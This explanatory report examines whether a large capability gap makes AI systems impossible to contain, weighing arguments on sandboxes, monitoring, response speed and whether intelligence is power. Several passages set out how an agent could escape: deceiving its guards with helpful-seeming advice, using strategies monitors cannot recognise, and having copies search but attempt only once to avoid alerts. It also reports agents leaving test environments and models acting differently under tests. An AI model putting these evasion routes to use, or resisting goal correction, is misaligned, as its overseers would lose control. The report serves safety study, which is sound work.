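# Does superior intelligence make AI systems impossible to contain?

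## The question and the terms it needs

AI containment is the effort to keep an artificial intelligence system within limits that people have set for it. It usually starts with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which developers run or test a program. An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps, writing and running code and using whatever tools its operators supply. Suppose a company puts an agent in a sandbox for a week to work on a large set of programming problems. The agent can reach only one machine outside the sandbox, a server from which it downloads software packages. A few engineers maintain the sandbox, check the logs, and can cut the connection or shut the agent down.

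The agent already works faster than the engineers and does some tasks better than they do. Its successors will be better still. People who study AI risk disagree about whether such systems can be contained. Some hold that an agent far more capable than its guards will escape any sandbox if its behaviour is aimed at escape. Others think skill is one of several factors that decide the outcome, and that a sound sandbox with an alert staff could hold a system much cleverer than the people who run it. Agents from several companies had already left their test environments when the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) set out to assess the argument in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*

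### What the words mean

A *capability gap* is how much better one side is than the other at the cognitive tasks a contest involves. The gap depends on the contest, since the agent may be much better than the engineers at finding software faults but worse at judging which of its actions would look odd to a person reading the logs. It also depends on what help each side has. Engineers with a second AI system to read the logs face a smaller gap than engineers who read them unaided.

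*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term more broadly, for AI that surpasses humans in "all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". A system that fits this broader definition already has military superiority, so the question of whether intelligence would be enough to gain it doesn't arise. The narrower, cognitive definition leaves that question open, as a definition should at the start of an inquiry.

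*Containment* means keeping a system from acting outside the limits set for it, whatever it is trying to do. ("Trying" is shorthand for what a system's behaviour tends towards, and implies nothing about an inner life.) *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the word in a second sense, for the emergency work of halting a system that has already escaped by cutting off its computers, networks or power. This report covers that work under response, one of the factors described below.

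*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrict or stop an AI system. Smaller, reversible cases are incidents. If an agent gets onto the internet overnight and its engineers shut it down the next morning, containment has failed, but nobody has lost control in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses a similar threshold. It describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

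Other definitions would bias the inquiry. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, collected many of them. A bill that two US senators introduced in 2025 includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, which on a plain reading covers many ordinary malfunctions. The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy document, is at the opposite extreme and describes a future system "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Under that wording, capability settles the question by definition, without any need to examine actual cases.

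People can also lose control without any system resisting them, by relying on AI for so many decisions that nobody really oversees them any more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes this passive form in its definition of loss of control. It could happen gradually, even with quite modest systems, and a sandbox would not prevent it. The dispute over containment concerns active loss of control, in which a system's own behaviour undermines the limits on it.

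### Three claims that people confuse

Much of the argument about containment runs together three statements that can be true or false separately:

A. A large enough capability gap defeats any containment.

B. Today, only the limited ability of AI systems prevents loss of control.

C. The gap is one factor among several, and the others can outweigh it.

Claim A is about a limit that AI systems may not have reached. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, came close to it in a November 2026 interview. The interviewer, Patel (2026), summarised him in *Paul Christiano* as saying that even a system trained wholly inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans very little chance of controlling it. The claim is meaningful only for systems that people run and get some use from, because a computer with no power is contained however intelligent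 the program on its disk is.

The claim is also ambiguous. It might mean that each arrangement of safeguards fails once AI systems become intelligent enough, in which case defenders could still keep up by building better arrangements as the systems improve. Or it might mean that no arrangement works once the gap in intelligence is large enough. Only the second meaning would make superintelligence impossible to contain, and the label A refers to that meaning from now on.

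Claim B is about the present, and it depends on the word "only". In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, but also that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxing would probably limit the harm if it were wrong about the rest. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Their view is close to B but weaker, since they treat limited capabilities as the main reason rather than the only one.

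Even if only weakness contains today's systems (B), it does not follow that nothing will contain them once they are strong (A). Today's safeguards may be poor because nobody has yet paid for good ones, so B could be true and A false. A could also be true and B false, because excellent safeguards could be containing today's agents and still fail against a superintelligence.

The modest version of claim C, that other factors can outweigh the gap up to some size, is compatible with A, but the ambitious version, that they can do so at any size, contradicts it. Writers in this camp do not always make clear which they mean. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, are cautiously optimistic that controls can keep pace with improving capabilities, given enough investment. This forecast falls short of a claim about every possible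 gap.

### Five factors

To compare a sandbox with a burglary or a chess match, we need the same five measurements of each. One is the capability gap, and the other four describe the conditions of the contest.

*Access* is the networks, credentials, tools and people that a system can reach. An agent with a cloud computing account has openings that a customer-service chatbot lacks, whatever their relative skill. A system with broad access may not need to break out. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, makes this point about tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet without escaping the sandbox, because they could do more than the testers intended.

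A *barrier* is anything that blocks an action outright, such as an isolated network or a missing permission. Stix and colleagues usefully distinguish access from barriers by separating the opportunities an environment offers a system from its authorisation to use them. The agent's download server is access, while a rule on that server that refuses all requests except those for named packages is a barrier.

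*Monitoring* means watching what a system does, and where possible its written reasoning, so that someone gets an alert. *Response* is what the defenders do after the alert, and how quickly. Either can fail without the other. According to Green, an OpenAI team saw one of the company's agents posting to an improvised message board in late May 2026 and did nothing. The company acted about five weeks later, in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed a server. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, lists the matching weaknesses as oversight too expensive to apply to enough actions, and oversight too slow to stop a bad one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from safety-critical industries that makes a similar division. The method treats control as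 a loop and looks for faults in its sensors, in its actuators (the parts that carry out a command) and in the delays between them.

### Why "does not determine" is weaker than "does not matter"

Suppose the agent in the invented sandbox starts working on a way out through the download server at six in the evening and needs six hours to finish. The engineers can cut the connection twenty minutes after they learn of a problem, but they learn of problems by reading the logs at nine each morning. The agent gets out at midnight, nine hours before anyone knows. In a second version, the engineers have an automatic monitor that raises an alert ten minutes after the first irregular request, and someone is on call to receive it. They cut the connection at half past six, when the agent still needs five and a half hours. The agent and the gap in the sandbox are the same in both versions, so the different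 outcome is due to the monitoring.

A more capable agent, in the same sandbox with the same monitor and on-call engineer, might escape in twelve minutes instead of six hours. The alert would arrive after ten minutes, but the engineer would cut the connection at the thirty-minute mark, eighteen minutes after the escape. In this case the gap changes the outcome, because the monitoring no longer prevents the escape.

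The arithmetic is a race. Write *T* for the time the agent needs, *d* for the time until an alert and *r* for the time the response takes. Containment holds if

*d* + *r* < *T*.

A wider gap shortens *T*. Barriers lengthen it, and extra access tends to shorten it, because the agent needs only the quickest route open to it. Real contests involve chance and more than one attempt, but even this crude version separates two claims that people often treat as one. Two cases with the same gap and different endings, like the first pair above, are enough to show that the gap *does not determine* the outcome. Showing that the gap *does not matter* would require that changing it never alters the ending, and the second agent is a counterexample. A story in which dull guards hold a brilliant prisoner therefore supports only the first claim.

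By the same inequality, A would hold if the gap either pushed *T* below any reaction time that people and their machines can manage, or made *d* infinite because the monitor never recognises what it is looking at. Carlsmith treats the second possibility as the central difficulty, since advanced systems might use strategies that humans could neither anticipate nor detect in progress. Opponents of A need barriers for which *T* stays long however intelligent the system is. Gruetzemacher, drawing on work at the research organisation RAND, relies on such barriers and wants defences based on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not get round. Much of the dispute is about how many such barriers exist, and whether a system behind them can still do anything useful.

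Evidence from small gaps cannot by itself refute A. If a thousand agents, each somewhat more skilled than its guards, spent a year in sandboxes and none got out, the record would look the same whether A was true or false, because A concerns only much larger gaps. Such a record can show a trend, however. If each generation of agents reduces *T* by more than the defenders reduce *d* + *r*, that is a bad sign for containment, and one can extrapolate from it, though the trend may not continue.

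The same caution applies to containment failures. If an agent of middling ability escapes through an obvious security gap, the escape is evidence of weak containment rather than superior intelligence. Weak evidence of danger is also not evidence of safety. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a structured review of the available tests, found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios and attributed this to immature tests rather than low risk.

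Nobody wants to make the observation that would most directly settle A. Its defenders therefore need to explain why the trend should continue all the way to certain failure, and its critics need a reason for confidence other than contests with small gaps.

### Containment and alignment

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend. It is not one of the five factors because it determines whether the contest takes place at all. On Carlsmith's account, a system goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best permitted one. Developers can guard against this by controlling the system's motives, which means working on what it values, or by controlling its options, which means making the rogue option harder to carry out.

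Containment and alignment each protect against failures of the other. Containment limits the damage if training has produced a system with the wrong aims. It is also useful when the aims are right. Stix and colleagues point out that malfunctions could still occur even if researchers solved alignment completely, and a person might deliberately direct an obedient system to undermine control. Alignment protects people if a containment barrier turns out to be flawed.

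A system that never tries to get out doesn't test the barriers or the monitoring. Suppose the rule on the download server had been faulty all year while the agent solved programming problems. The logs would show no breakout, just as they would if the rule had been perfect. A record with no breakouts is evidence of good containment only to the extent that something tested the containment, which is why testers sometimes instruct a system to try to get out.

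Good behaviour in a sandbox is also ambiguous because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly identify test prompts as tests and can behave differently when they do. A system's conduct under observation may therefore be a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere, so developers can't rely on a period of successful containment alone to establish that the system is safe to let out.

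How well each safeguard works probably depends on how much more intelligent the AI is than the people overseeing it. Carlsmith suggests that restricting an AI's options is most promising for systems short of superintelligence, and that developers who build superintelligence will likely also need a mature science of AI motives. Effective oversight of a superintelligent agent would take superhuman cognitive work. If people cannot do that work, they must get it from other AI systems, which they would first need grounds to trust.

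## The argument that a large enough gap defeats any containment

The argument that a large enough gap in intelligence defeats any containment predates the AI systems it is now applied to. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the starkest version. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that life on Earth will end if companies succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything, according to "If someone builds it, will everyone die?", a review in The Argument. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligence would be fundamentally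 uncontrollable.

People inside the AI companies also hold versions of this view. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic because he believed it was racing OpenAI to build systems that would be difficult if not impossible to control, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Put together, the arguments run roughly like this:

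1. AI systems can become far better than any human at the tasks that containment involves, such as finding software faults and predicting what people will do.
2. A system that people get some use from has a channel to the outside world, even if the channel is only text that someone reads.
3. Every such channel leaves some way out.
4. Beyond a certain capability gap, a system whose behaviour is aimed at getting out will find a way and complete it before its guards can recognise the attempt and stop it.

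Conclusion: beyond that gap, no containment holds a system that is in use and aimed at getting out.

Claim A follows from premises 2 to 4. Premise 1 is the further claim that AI could reach a gap that large. Predicting a real loss of control also requires assuming that some system with such a lead will try to get out. Bensinger and colleagues defend that assumption separately, arguing that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals and that those goals would very likely be wrong.

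They also give the fullest defence of premise 1. They argue that human intelligence is not a natural limit, because accidents of biology held it back. The birth canal, for instance, limited the size of the brain, whereas giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. An AI can also help to redesign itself, and each improvement may speed up the next. Their historical example is the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. This is good evidence that machines need not stay at the human level for long. But Go has a clear score and allows unlimited practice, unlike deceiving a security engineer, so the example is weaker evidence that AI would pass the human level as quickly in the skills needed to escape.

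### Speed

Vinge asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that over years of subjective time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally let the prisoner escape.

At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. If a master needs one minute to read a message, the prisoner has almost two years to plan the next one. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but even two weeks would give it 38,000 years of thought.

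Aguirre uses smaller ratios. In one of his examples, a company runs fifty times faster than its chief executive, and in another, a person runs a thousand times faster than the government trying to control them. The table applies all three ratios to the invented sandbox described earlier, where the engineers needed thirty minutes to get an alert and cut the connection, or a whole night if nobody was watching.

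| Speed advantage | Thinking time in a 30-minute reaction | Thinking time in an 8-hour night |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 25 hours | 17 days |
| 1,000 times | 3 weeks | 11 months |
| 1,000,000 times | 57 years | 900 years |

It is hard to say which row is realistic. Bensinger and colleagues point out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, but an AI may need a great many switching steps for a single thought, so the hardware ratio is a poor estimate of the ratio of thinking speeds.

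The effect on the race between escape and response is easy to write down. Let *W* be the thinking that an escape requires, measured in the system's own time, *s* its speed advantage, and *E* the time it must spend waiting for things to happen outside. The time to escape is then

*T* = *W*/*s* + *E*.

As *s* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, while the second doesn't change. In Vinge's story, *E* is the time the masters take to read the advice and act on it. If the advice is to install software that takes three days to install, the escape takes at least three days, however fast the prisoner thinks. The delay helps the masters only if they notice during it that something is wrong, and they have no reason to look, because the advice seems helpful. So I think the story depends at least as much on deception as on speed.

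Speed alone also supports only the weaker reading of claim A. For any fixed amount of thinking *W*, some value of *s* makes the first term negligible, but defenders can respond with a sandbox that takes more thinking to escape. Showing that no sandbox would work requires a reason why every useful sandbox has a way out.

### The channel that makes a system useful

Vinge's prisoner never breaks a lock. The masters open the door themselves, because they wanted advice and took it. (In the version he published in a magazine, *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote only that the prisoner would find a way to escape, which hides this feature of the story.)

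Bostrom raises the same difficulty for *boxing*, which means restricting an AI's physical and informational contact with the world. An AI must interact with the world to be useful, and small interactions are hard to eliminate, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, which summarises his chapter on control. Boxing can reduce this contact, but eliminating it would also remove the reason for building the system.

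Bostrom found a similar trade-off in *stunting*, which means limiting an AI's abilities or information. Developers may struggle to limit a system enough to make it safe but still useful, and a strong AI might infer a lot from very little information. He also considered *tripwires*, tests that shut a system down if it crosses some boundary. Someone has to decide in advance what to test for.

None of this proves premise 3. It shows that a useful channel carries influence outwards, but not that every such channel carries enough influence for an escape. A system that may only answer yes or no to questions about bridge design has a channel, but it is not obvious how it could use that channel to escape.

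The engineer Eric Drexler thought that rules or physical confinement would let people examine and use a superhuman machine's results safely. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. This part of the argument gives a reason to expect developers to abandon good containment, but it leaves open whether the containment would have worked.

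### Strategies that the guards cannot imagine

Vinge called a mind that is like a human's but faster *weakly superhuman*. He thought a *strongly superhuman* mind would differ more profoundly. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, greatly sped up, would produce even one human insight in a thousand years of thinking like a dog. If some problems are beyond a kind of mind, extra time doesn't help it solve them.

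People guarding a strongly superhuman system are in the dog's position. They may have complete logs and plenty of time and still not recognise an escape in progress, because they lack the concept needed to understand it. In that case *d*, the time until an alert, is infinite. Tripwires also fail, because nobody can set one across a route they have not thought of.

This is the most important mechanism and the hardest to illustrate, because a human could imagine any strategy that a human author can describe. Bostrom's book has a case that comes fairly close. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an automated search to design an electronic circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. One of the resulting circuits produced it by working as a radio receiver and picking up signals from nearby computers, which nobody had considered as an input to the experiment.

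The search had almost no intelligence, so the case shows how incomplete a designer's list of channels can be even without a clever opponent. But the researchers worked out afterwards what had happened, so humans could understand the trick even though they had not foreseen it. The argument needs more than surprise, because the strategies must stay unrecognised until they have been carried out, but they need not be permanently incomprehensible.

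### Copies and inventions

A developer who has one superhuman system can usually run many. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre expects such systems to form groups much larger and more effective than any human organisation. Copies of one program start with the same knowledge, and probably with similar goals if their training gave them any, so they may need less of the negotiation and training that slow down human teams.

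Running many copies of an AI helps it most with searching. Suppose a thousand copies each study a different part of the sandbox's software, and each has one chance in a thousand of finding a usable fault. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With five thousand copies it is over 99%. This advantage lasts only while the copies study the software without acting on it. If they start making attempts, and each has a 1% chance of raising an alert, a thousand attempts will almost certainly raise at least one. A large group that wanted to stay hidden would therefore do better to have many copies search but make only one attempt.

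Finally, a much more intelligent system might escape by inventing new technology. Bostrom listed six cognitive "superpowers" that a superintelligence might have: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. He thought that a system with the first could use it to acquire the others. It could use hacking against a sandbox and manipulation against the staff. Technological research matters because defenders build barriers against the technology they know about. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the Aztecs' first encounter with Spanish guns.

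However, much research needs experiments, and a system in a sandbox has no laboratory. The time experiments take is part of the outside time *E*. New technology therefore seems less relevant to the escape itself than to what a system could do after it got out or people gave it a laboratory.

### Aguirre's five requirements

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre asks for *meaningful human control*, which goes beyond containment. He defines it as people's ability to comprehend the system, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks all five become harder as the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought grows, though for somewhat different reasons.

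An AI system's work can be hard for people to follow because of its volume as well as its difficulty. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (2025), Aguirre gave the examples of a system running at fifty times human speed and fifty systems working in parallel. Fifty systems each running at that speed would produce 2,500 hours of work every hour, which is more than a full-time reviewer works in a year.

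Changing a system's goals is difficult because, in Aguirre's view, control is inherently adversarial. Bostrom had explained why this is so. A system will usually achieve less of its current goal if people replace that goal, so it will tend to act in ways that prevent the replacement. Boundaries fail because a system that optimises hard for one thing will use any option the boundaries don't rule out.

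Delay makes it hard for a supervisor to override the decisions of a much faster system. For a system running a thousand times faster than its supervisor, waiting one minute for a reply is equivalent to waiting about seventeen hours. The system must either wait, losing most of the advantage of its speed, or decide for itself. An emergency shutdown must also take effect before the system can act to prevent it. The shutdown has to reach every copy, and people have to be willing to use it even if they have come to depend on the system. Aguirre therefore counts autonomous proliferation and economic pressure to delegate among the obstacles.

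Aguirre's analogy of the slow chief executive illustrates how this could happen without any hostility. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes the analogy and finds it quite persuasive. While the executive sleeps, several working weeks pass at the company. The staff mean well but cannot wait, so they develop ways to work around their boss, and power gradually moves to the people who can act in time. In a more extreme version, Aguirre imagines a loyal AI whose creator is a potted fern. The AI can ask the fern only one question a week, so it would have to make most decisions itself, however obedient it was.

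These stories support a conclusion about control that is broader than claim A. The executive's company has not broken out of anything, and a system in a sealed sandbox could be contained even if its engineers didn't understand it. Only the requirements on boundaries and shutdown are directly about containment, though comprehension contributes by helping with monitoring.

Aguirre also allows an exception. He accepts that controlled superintelligence might in theory be possible through formally verified systems (ones with mathematical proofs that they meet a specification) whose developers expand their capabilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. Bensinger and colleagues make a similar qualification when they predict extinction from superintelligence built with anything like current methods. Vinge called confinement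 "intrinsically impractical", which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. So some of the best-known proponents of the argument stop short of claim A in its strict form, although they would probably say that the difference has little practical importance at present. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is more categorical. His paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones.

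### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

A natural response is to ask how exactly the system would get out. Yudkowsky has long answered with an analogy to chess. When an amateur plays the strongest chess program, nobody can reliably predict the program's moves, but everyone can predict that the amateur will lose. Anyone who could reliably predict the moves could play as well as the program does. Predicting the loss requires knowing only that the program's moves tend towards winning and that it is much better than the amateur at finding such moves.

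This argument is a good reply to anyone who treats the lack of a detailed escape plan as proof of safety. If the gap were large and an escape route existed, we would expect to be unable to describe it. But we would also be unable to describe one if none existed, so our failure to do so is weak evidence either way. We can be confident in the chess prediction because we know the stronger player has winning moves available, but whether a contained AI has a way out is still in dispute.

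The analogy assumes several other things about the contest:

- The game is closed. Both players see the whole board, and the rules fix every legal move. An AI in a sandbox may lack facts that no amount of thinking can supply. It may also have moves that its guards don't know are legal, so dropping this assumption could help either side.
- The players start with equal material. A prisoner and a prison do not, and a strong player who starts with only a king and a pawn can lose to a mediocre one with a full set of pieces.
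- No umpire helps the weaker side. A chess arbiter applies fixed rules neutrally, while the operators of a sandbox write the rules and can change them during the game.
- Nobody can stop play. The amateur may not switch off the program when the position starts to look bad, which is exactly what engineers with a working alarm would do.

A defender of the argument can reply to the last two points that the engineers will not know when to intervene, because a strong player's trap looks like an ordinary position until it closes. That may well be right, but the argument then depends on the claim that the engineers will not notice the trap, which the chess analogy does not establish.

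### What would count against the premises

Premise 1 is empirical. It would lose support if AI systems stalled near the level of the best humans at finding software faults or predicting people's behaviour, despite large increases in computing power and training. Superhuman results in games or mathematics would not settle whether the premise is true, because escape may depend on a different skill.

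Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, because a system that affects no one is useless. The empirical question is how narrow the channel can be while the system remains worth running. If a developer could get most of the value of a superhuman system from answers that a simple program can check, the premise would still be true but would matter much less.

Premise 3 is partly mathematical and partly empirical. A single useful system behind a barrier that demonstrably lets through only harmless outputs would refute it. By making an exception for verified systems, Aguirre in effect admits that such a barrier might exist. A proof about the software would not be enough, because the hardware and the people who act on the outputs are also part of the channel. In support of the premise, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) appeals to an undecidability proof.

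Premise 4 is also empirical, and tests can provide evidence against it. Testers could have increasingly capable systems try to escape the same sandbox, with the same monitors. If the success rate levelled off while capability kept rising, or if weak monitors kept catching much stronger systems, the premise would look less likely. A defender of claim A could still reply that the decisive gap is larger than any tested, but would then need an independent reason to think it exists.

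## The argument that intelligence is not power

Claim A is that a system that thinks much better than its guards would get past them. Several critics doubt that better thinking would be enough. They expect AI to outperform people at many tasks, but they think that people achieve their goals mainly through tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge, and that an AI system would need the same things.

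### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the broadest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide what people loosely call intelligence into *capability*, what a system is able to do, and *power*, the ability to modify one's environment. For example, a chess program with superhuman capability can only move pieces on a board, so it has less power than a town official of ordinary talents who can close a road.

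Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a loss of control takes two steps. Increasing capabilities must first give an AI system power, and the system must then use that power against human interests. They think writers on superintelligence have largely given up on preventing the first step and rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they would instead focus on the first step by keeping dangerous amounts of power away from capable systems.

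Their historical evidence is that people today can alter the planet's climate even though they differ little biologically from their distant ancestors. The difference lies in knowledge and technology. They remark that modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

They think discussions of control concentrate too much on two extremes. One is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI while it runs. The other is having a person approve every action. That wastes most of the benefit of automation, so the person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less careful competitor. Between these extremes they list many other kinds of control, often from older engineering fields, which fit the four conditions of a containment contest fairly well:

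| Condition | Controls that Narayanan and Kapoor list |
|---|---|
| Access | Least privilege, which gives each system only the resources its task needs |
| Barriers | Access controls on sensitive data and tools; formal verification of critical code |
| Monitoring | Audits; real-time alerts; language models that judge proposed actions; simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones |
| Response | Circuit breakers that halt operations past a threshold; fail-safes; designs that keep actions reversible |

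A weakness of this argument is that capability is one way to get power. Critics of the essay argue that people got all that technology through intelligence. The same problem arises in a sandbox, where the separation between capability and power depends on the barriers that maintain it. Least privilege withholds access from an agent, but software enforces the restriction, so an agent that is very good at finding software faults may be able to take access it was not given.

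Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to be cautious. A system that took commands too literally would fail at some minor job long before anyone gave it an important one. But a system that behaved well only during tests would pass them. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and armed forces may be the organisations under most pressure to hand power to AI early.

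### Whether AI can get ahead of people who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that intelligence is poorly defined, especially for comparisons between species, and does not lie on a single scale. They also argue that people can absorb other intelligences into their own by using them as tools. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

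The lack of a universal scale of intelligence matters little for containment, because people can tell without one that an agent finds ten times as many software faults as its engineers do.

The second reason is true partly by definition. If every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people with AI, then AI can never get ahead of them. The definition also assumes that the AI is working for the people. In a containment contest, one AI system is the opponent, and the engineers have only the help they can get from other AI systems.

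Narayanan and Kapoor concede that chess is an exception, because a human paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to speed, which they think is irrelevant in most areas. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts. Critics cite tasks where speed was not the main obstacle. AI systems have predicted protein structures far more accurately than earlier methods did, and have proved theorems that had occupied mathematicians for years.

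The two authors also predicted that AI would surpass people as completely as it does in chess in only a few real-world tasks, because in many areas chance sets a limit that people have nearly reached. For example, they expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. By mid-2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, language models had overtaken the median member of the public but still trailed the best human forecasters. The institute projected from the trend that the models would match those forecasters in 2027. That would not yet refute the prediction, but it would come close to doing so.

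### The long wait for technology

In the web-book *Better without AI*, David Chapman questions the common argument that because people are more intelligent than chimpanzees and have far more power, something more intelligent than people should have more power still. Chapman writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. The technologies that made them more powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the dramatic gains since the Industrial Revolution almost certainly did not come from better brains.

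The date when humans became powerful is debatable, since people with fire and stone tools had settled every continent except Antarctica more than ten thousand years ago. But whichever date is used, humans were intelligent long before they were powerful, which would be strange if intelligence brought power by itself.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (the "x" is for "existential"), makes a similar point by comparing two invented people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American of this century, can order drinks from overseas. Bob's power comes from discoveries made between their lifetimes and from the institutions that let strangers coordinate. A machine somewhat cleverer than one person should therefore not be able to out-invent a society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several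 years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann.

Chimpanzees have had just as much time, however, and have accumulated nothing comparable. Human brains are about three times as heavy as theirs and have adaptations for language and teaching. This history suggests that intelligence was necessary for human power but not sufficient without culture.

An AI system would not have to wait for culture to accumulate, because developers train it on much of what people have written down. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than humans at extracting information from this writing and at coordinating. If so, they may be better placed than a comparison of individual minds suggests. Her comparison with the Manhattan Project also assumes a small number of systems, whereas a developer can run many copies. Grace accepts that the total amount of AI thinking matters. She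 thinks systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

An AI system cannot get a place in society from reading. Bob's power depends on being able to own things, earn wages and hold a job. People may decline to let an AI system do any of these, which is one way of limiting its access.

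### Money, allies and trust

Grace also doubts that greater intelligence eventually outweighs every other advantage. Elephants do not rule gnats, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but unlikely to let them dominate others. Money, social standing and allies also help people gain power, and an AI system might start with none of them. Employers who could not verify its aims would also have a reason to prefer a weaker tool that they understood.

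These examples are fairly weak evidence about containment. An elephant has nothing to gain from ruling gnats, and a salary measures how much employers will pay for a skill, which is a poor guide to how much the skill would help someone get past a guard. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that the objections disappear under a slightly different version of the argument. One difference that matters is how large a gap in capability the argument assumes. Grace defines superhuman systems as *somewhat* more capable than the most capable human. For vastly more capable systems, we can learn very little from the earnings of clever people.

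Grace could answer that the capability an AI needs to be dangerous rises over time. A system able to overpower the world of 2022 might fail against a later world with years of practice in controlling AI. That is a fair reply to anyone who imagines a superintelligence arriving in today's world, but it doesn't show that defenders will keep up with AI.

Grace's discussion of *headroom*, the room for improvement above human performance, is more useful here. Noughts and crosses has none, because a competent person can force a draw against any opponent. She expects plenty of headroom in competitive tasks where the value of a skill depends on being better than an opponent who keeps improving. Most containment looks like one of these tasks. To hold at any capability gap, a sandbox would need a defence that no amount of skill can beat, as there is in noughts and crosses.

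Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Planning far ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) sort tasks by how soon someone can judge the result. An engineer's bridge design can be judged before anyone builds the bridge, but nobody knows whether a chief executive's ten-year strategy is good until the company has followed it. Barak and Edelman expect AI to bring great advantages in the first kind of work and much smaller ones in the second.

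People who argue that intelligence is not power mainly reason that the world becomes harder to predict the further ahead one looks. A sophisticated weather model is much more accurate than a simple one over a few days, but over long periods both do little better than the seasonal average. Similarly, a plan with many branching moves and countermoves loses its value once events become unpredictable.

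Barak and Edelman cite test scores from the Swedish army as evidence. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They argue that leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers if the ability to process information quickly were the key to leadership.

They also expect long-term planning to be hard to train. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would rarely get a reward to learn from. Developers have since found ways to lengthen the tasks AI systems can complete on their own. In July 2025, *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) noted that this length had recently been doubling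 about every seven months. Even a task of several days, though, is much shorter than a ten-year strategy.

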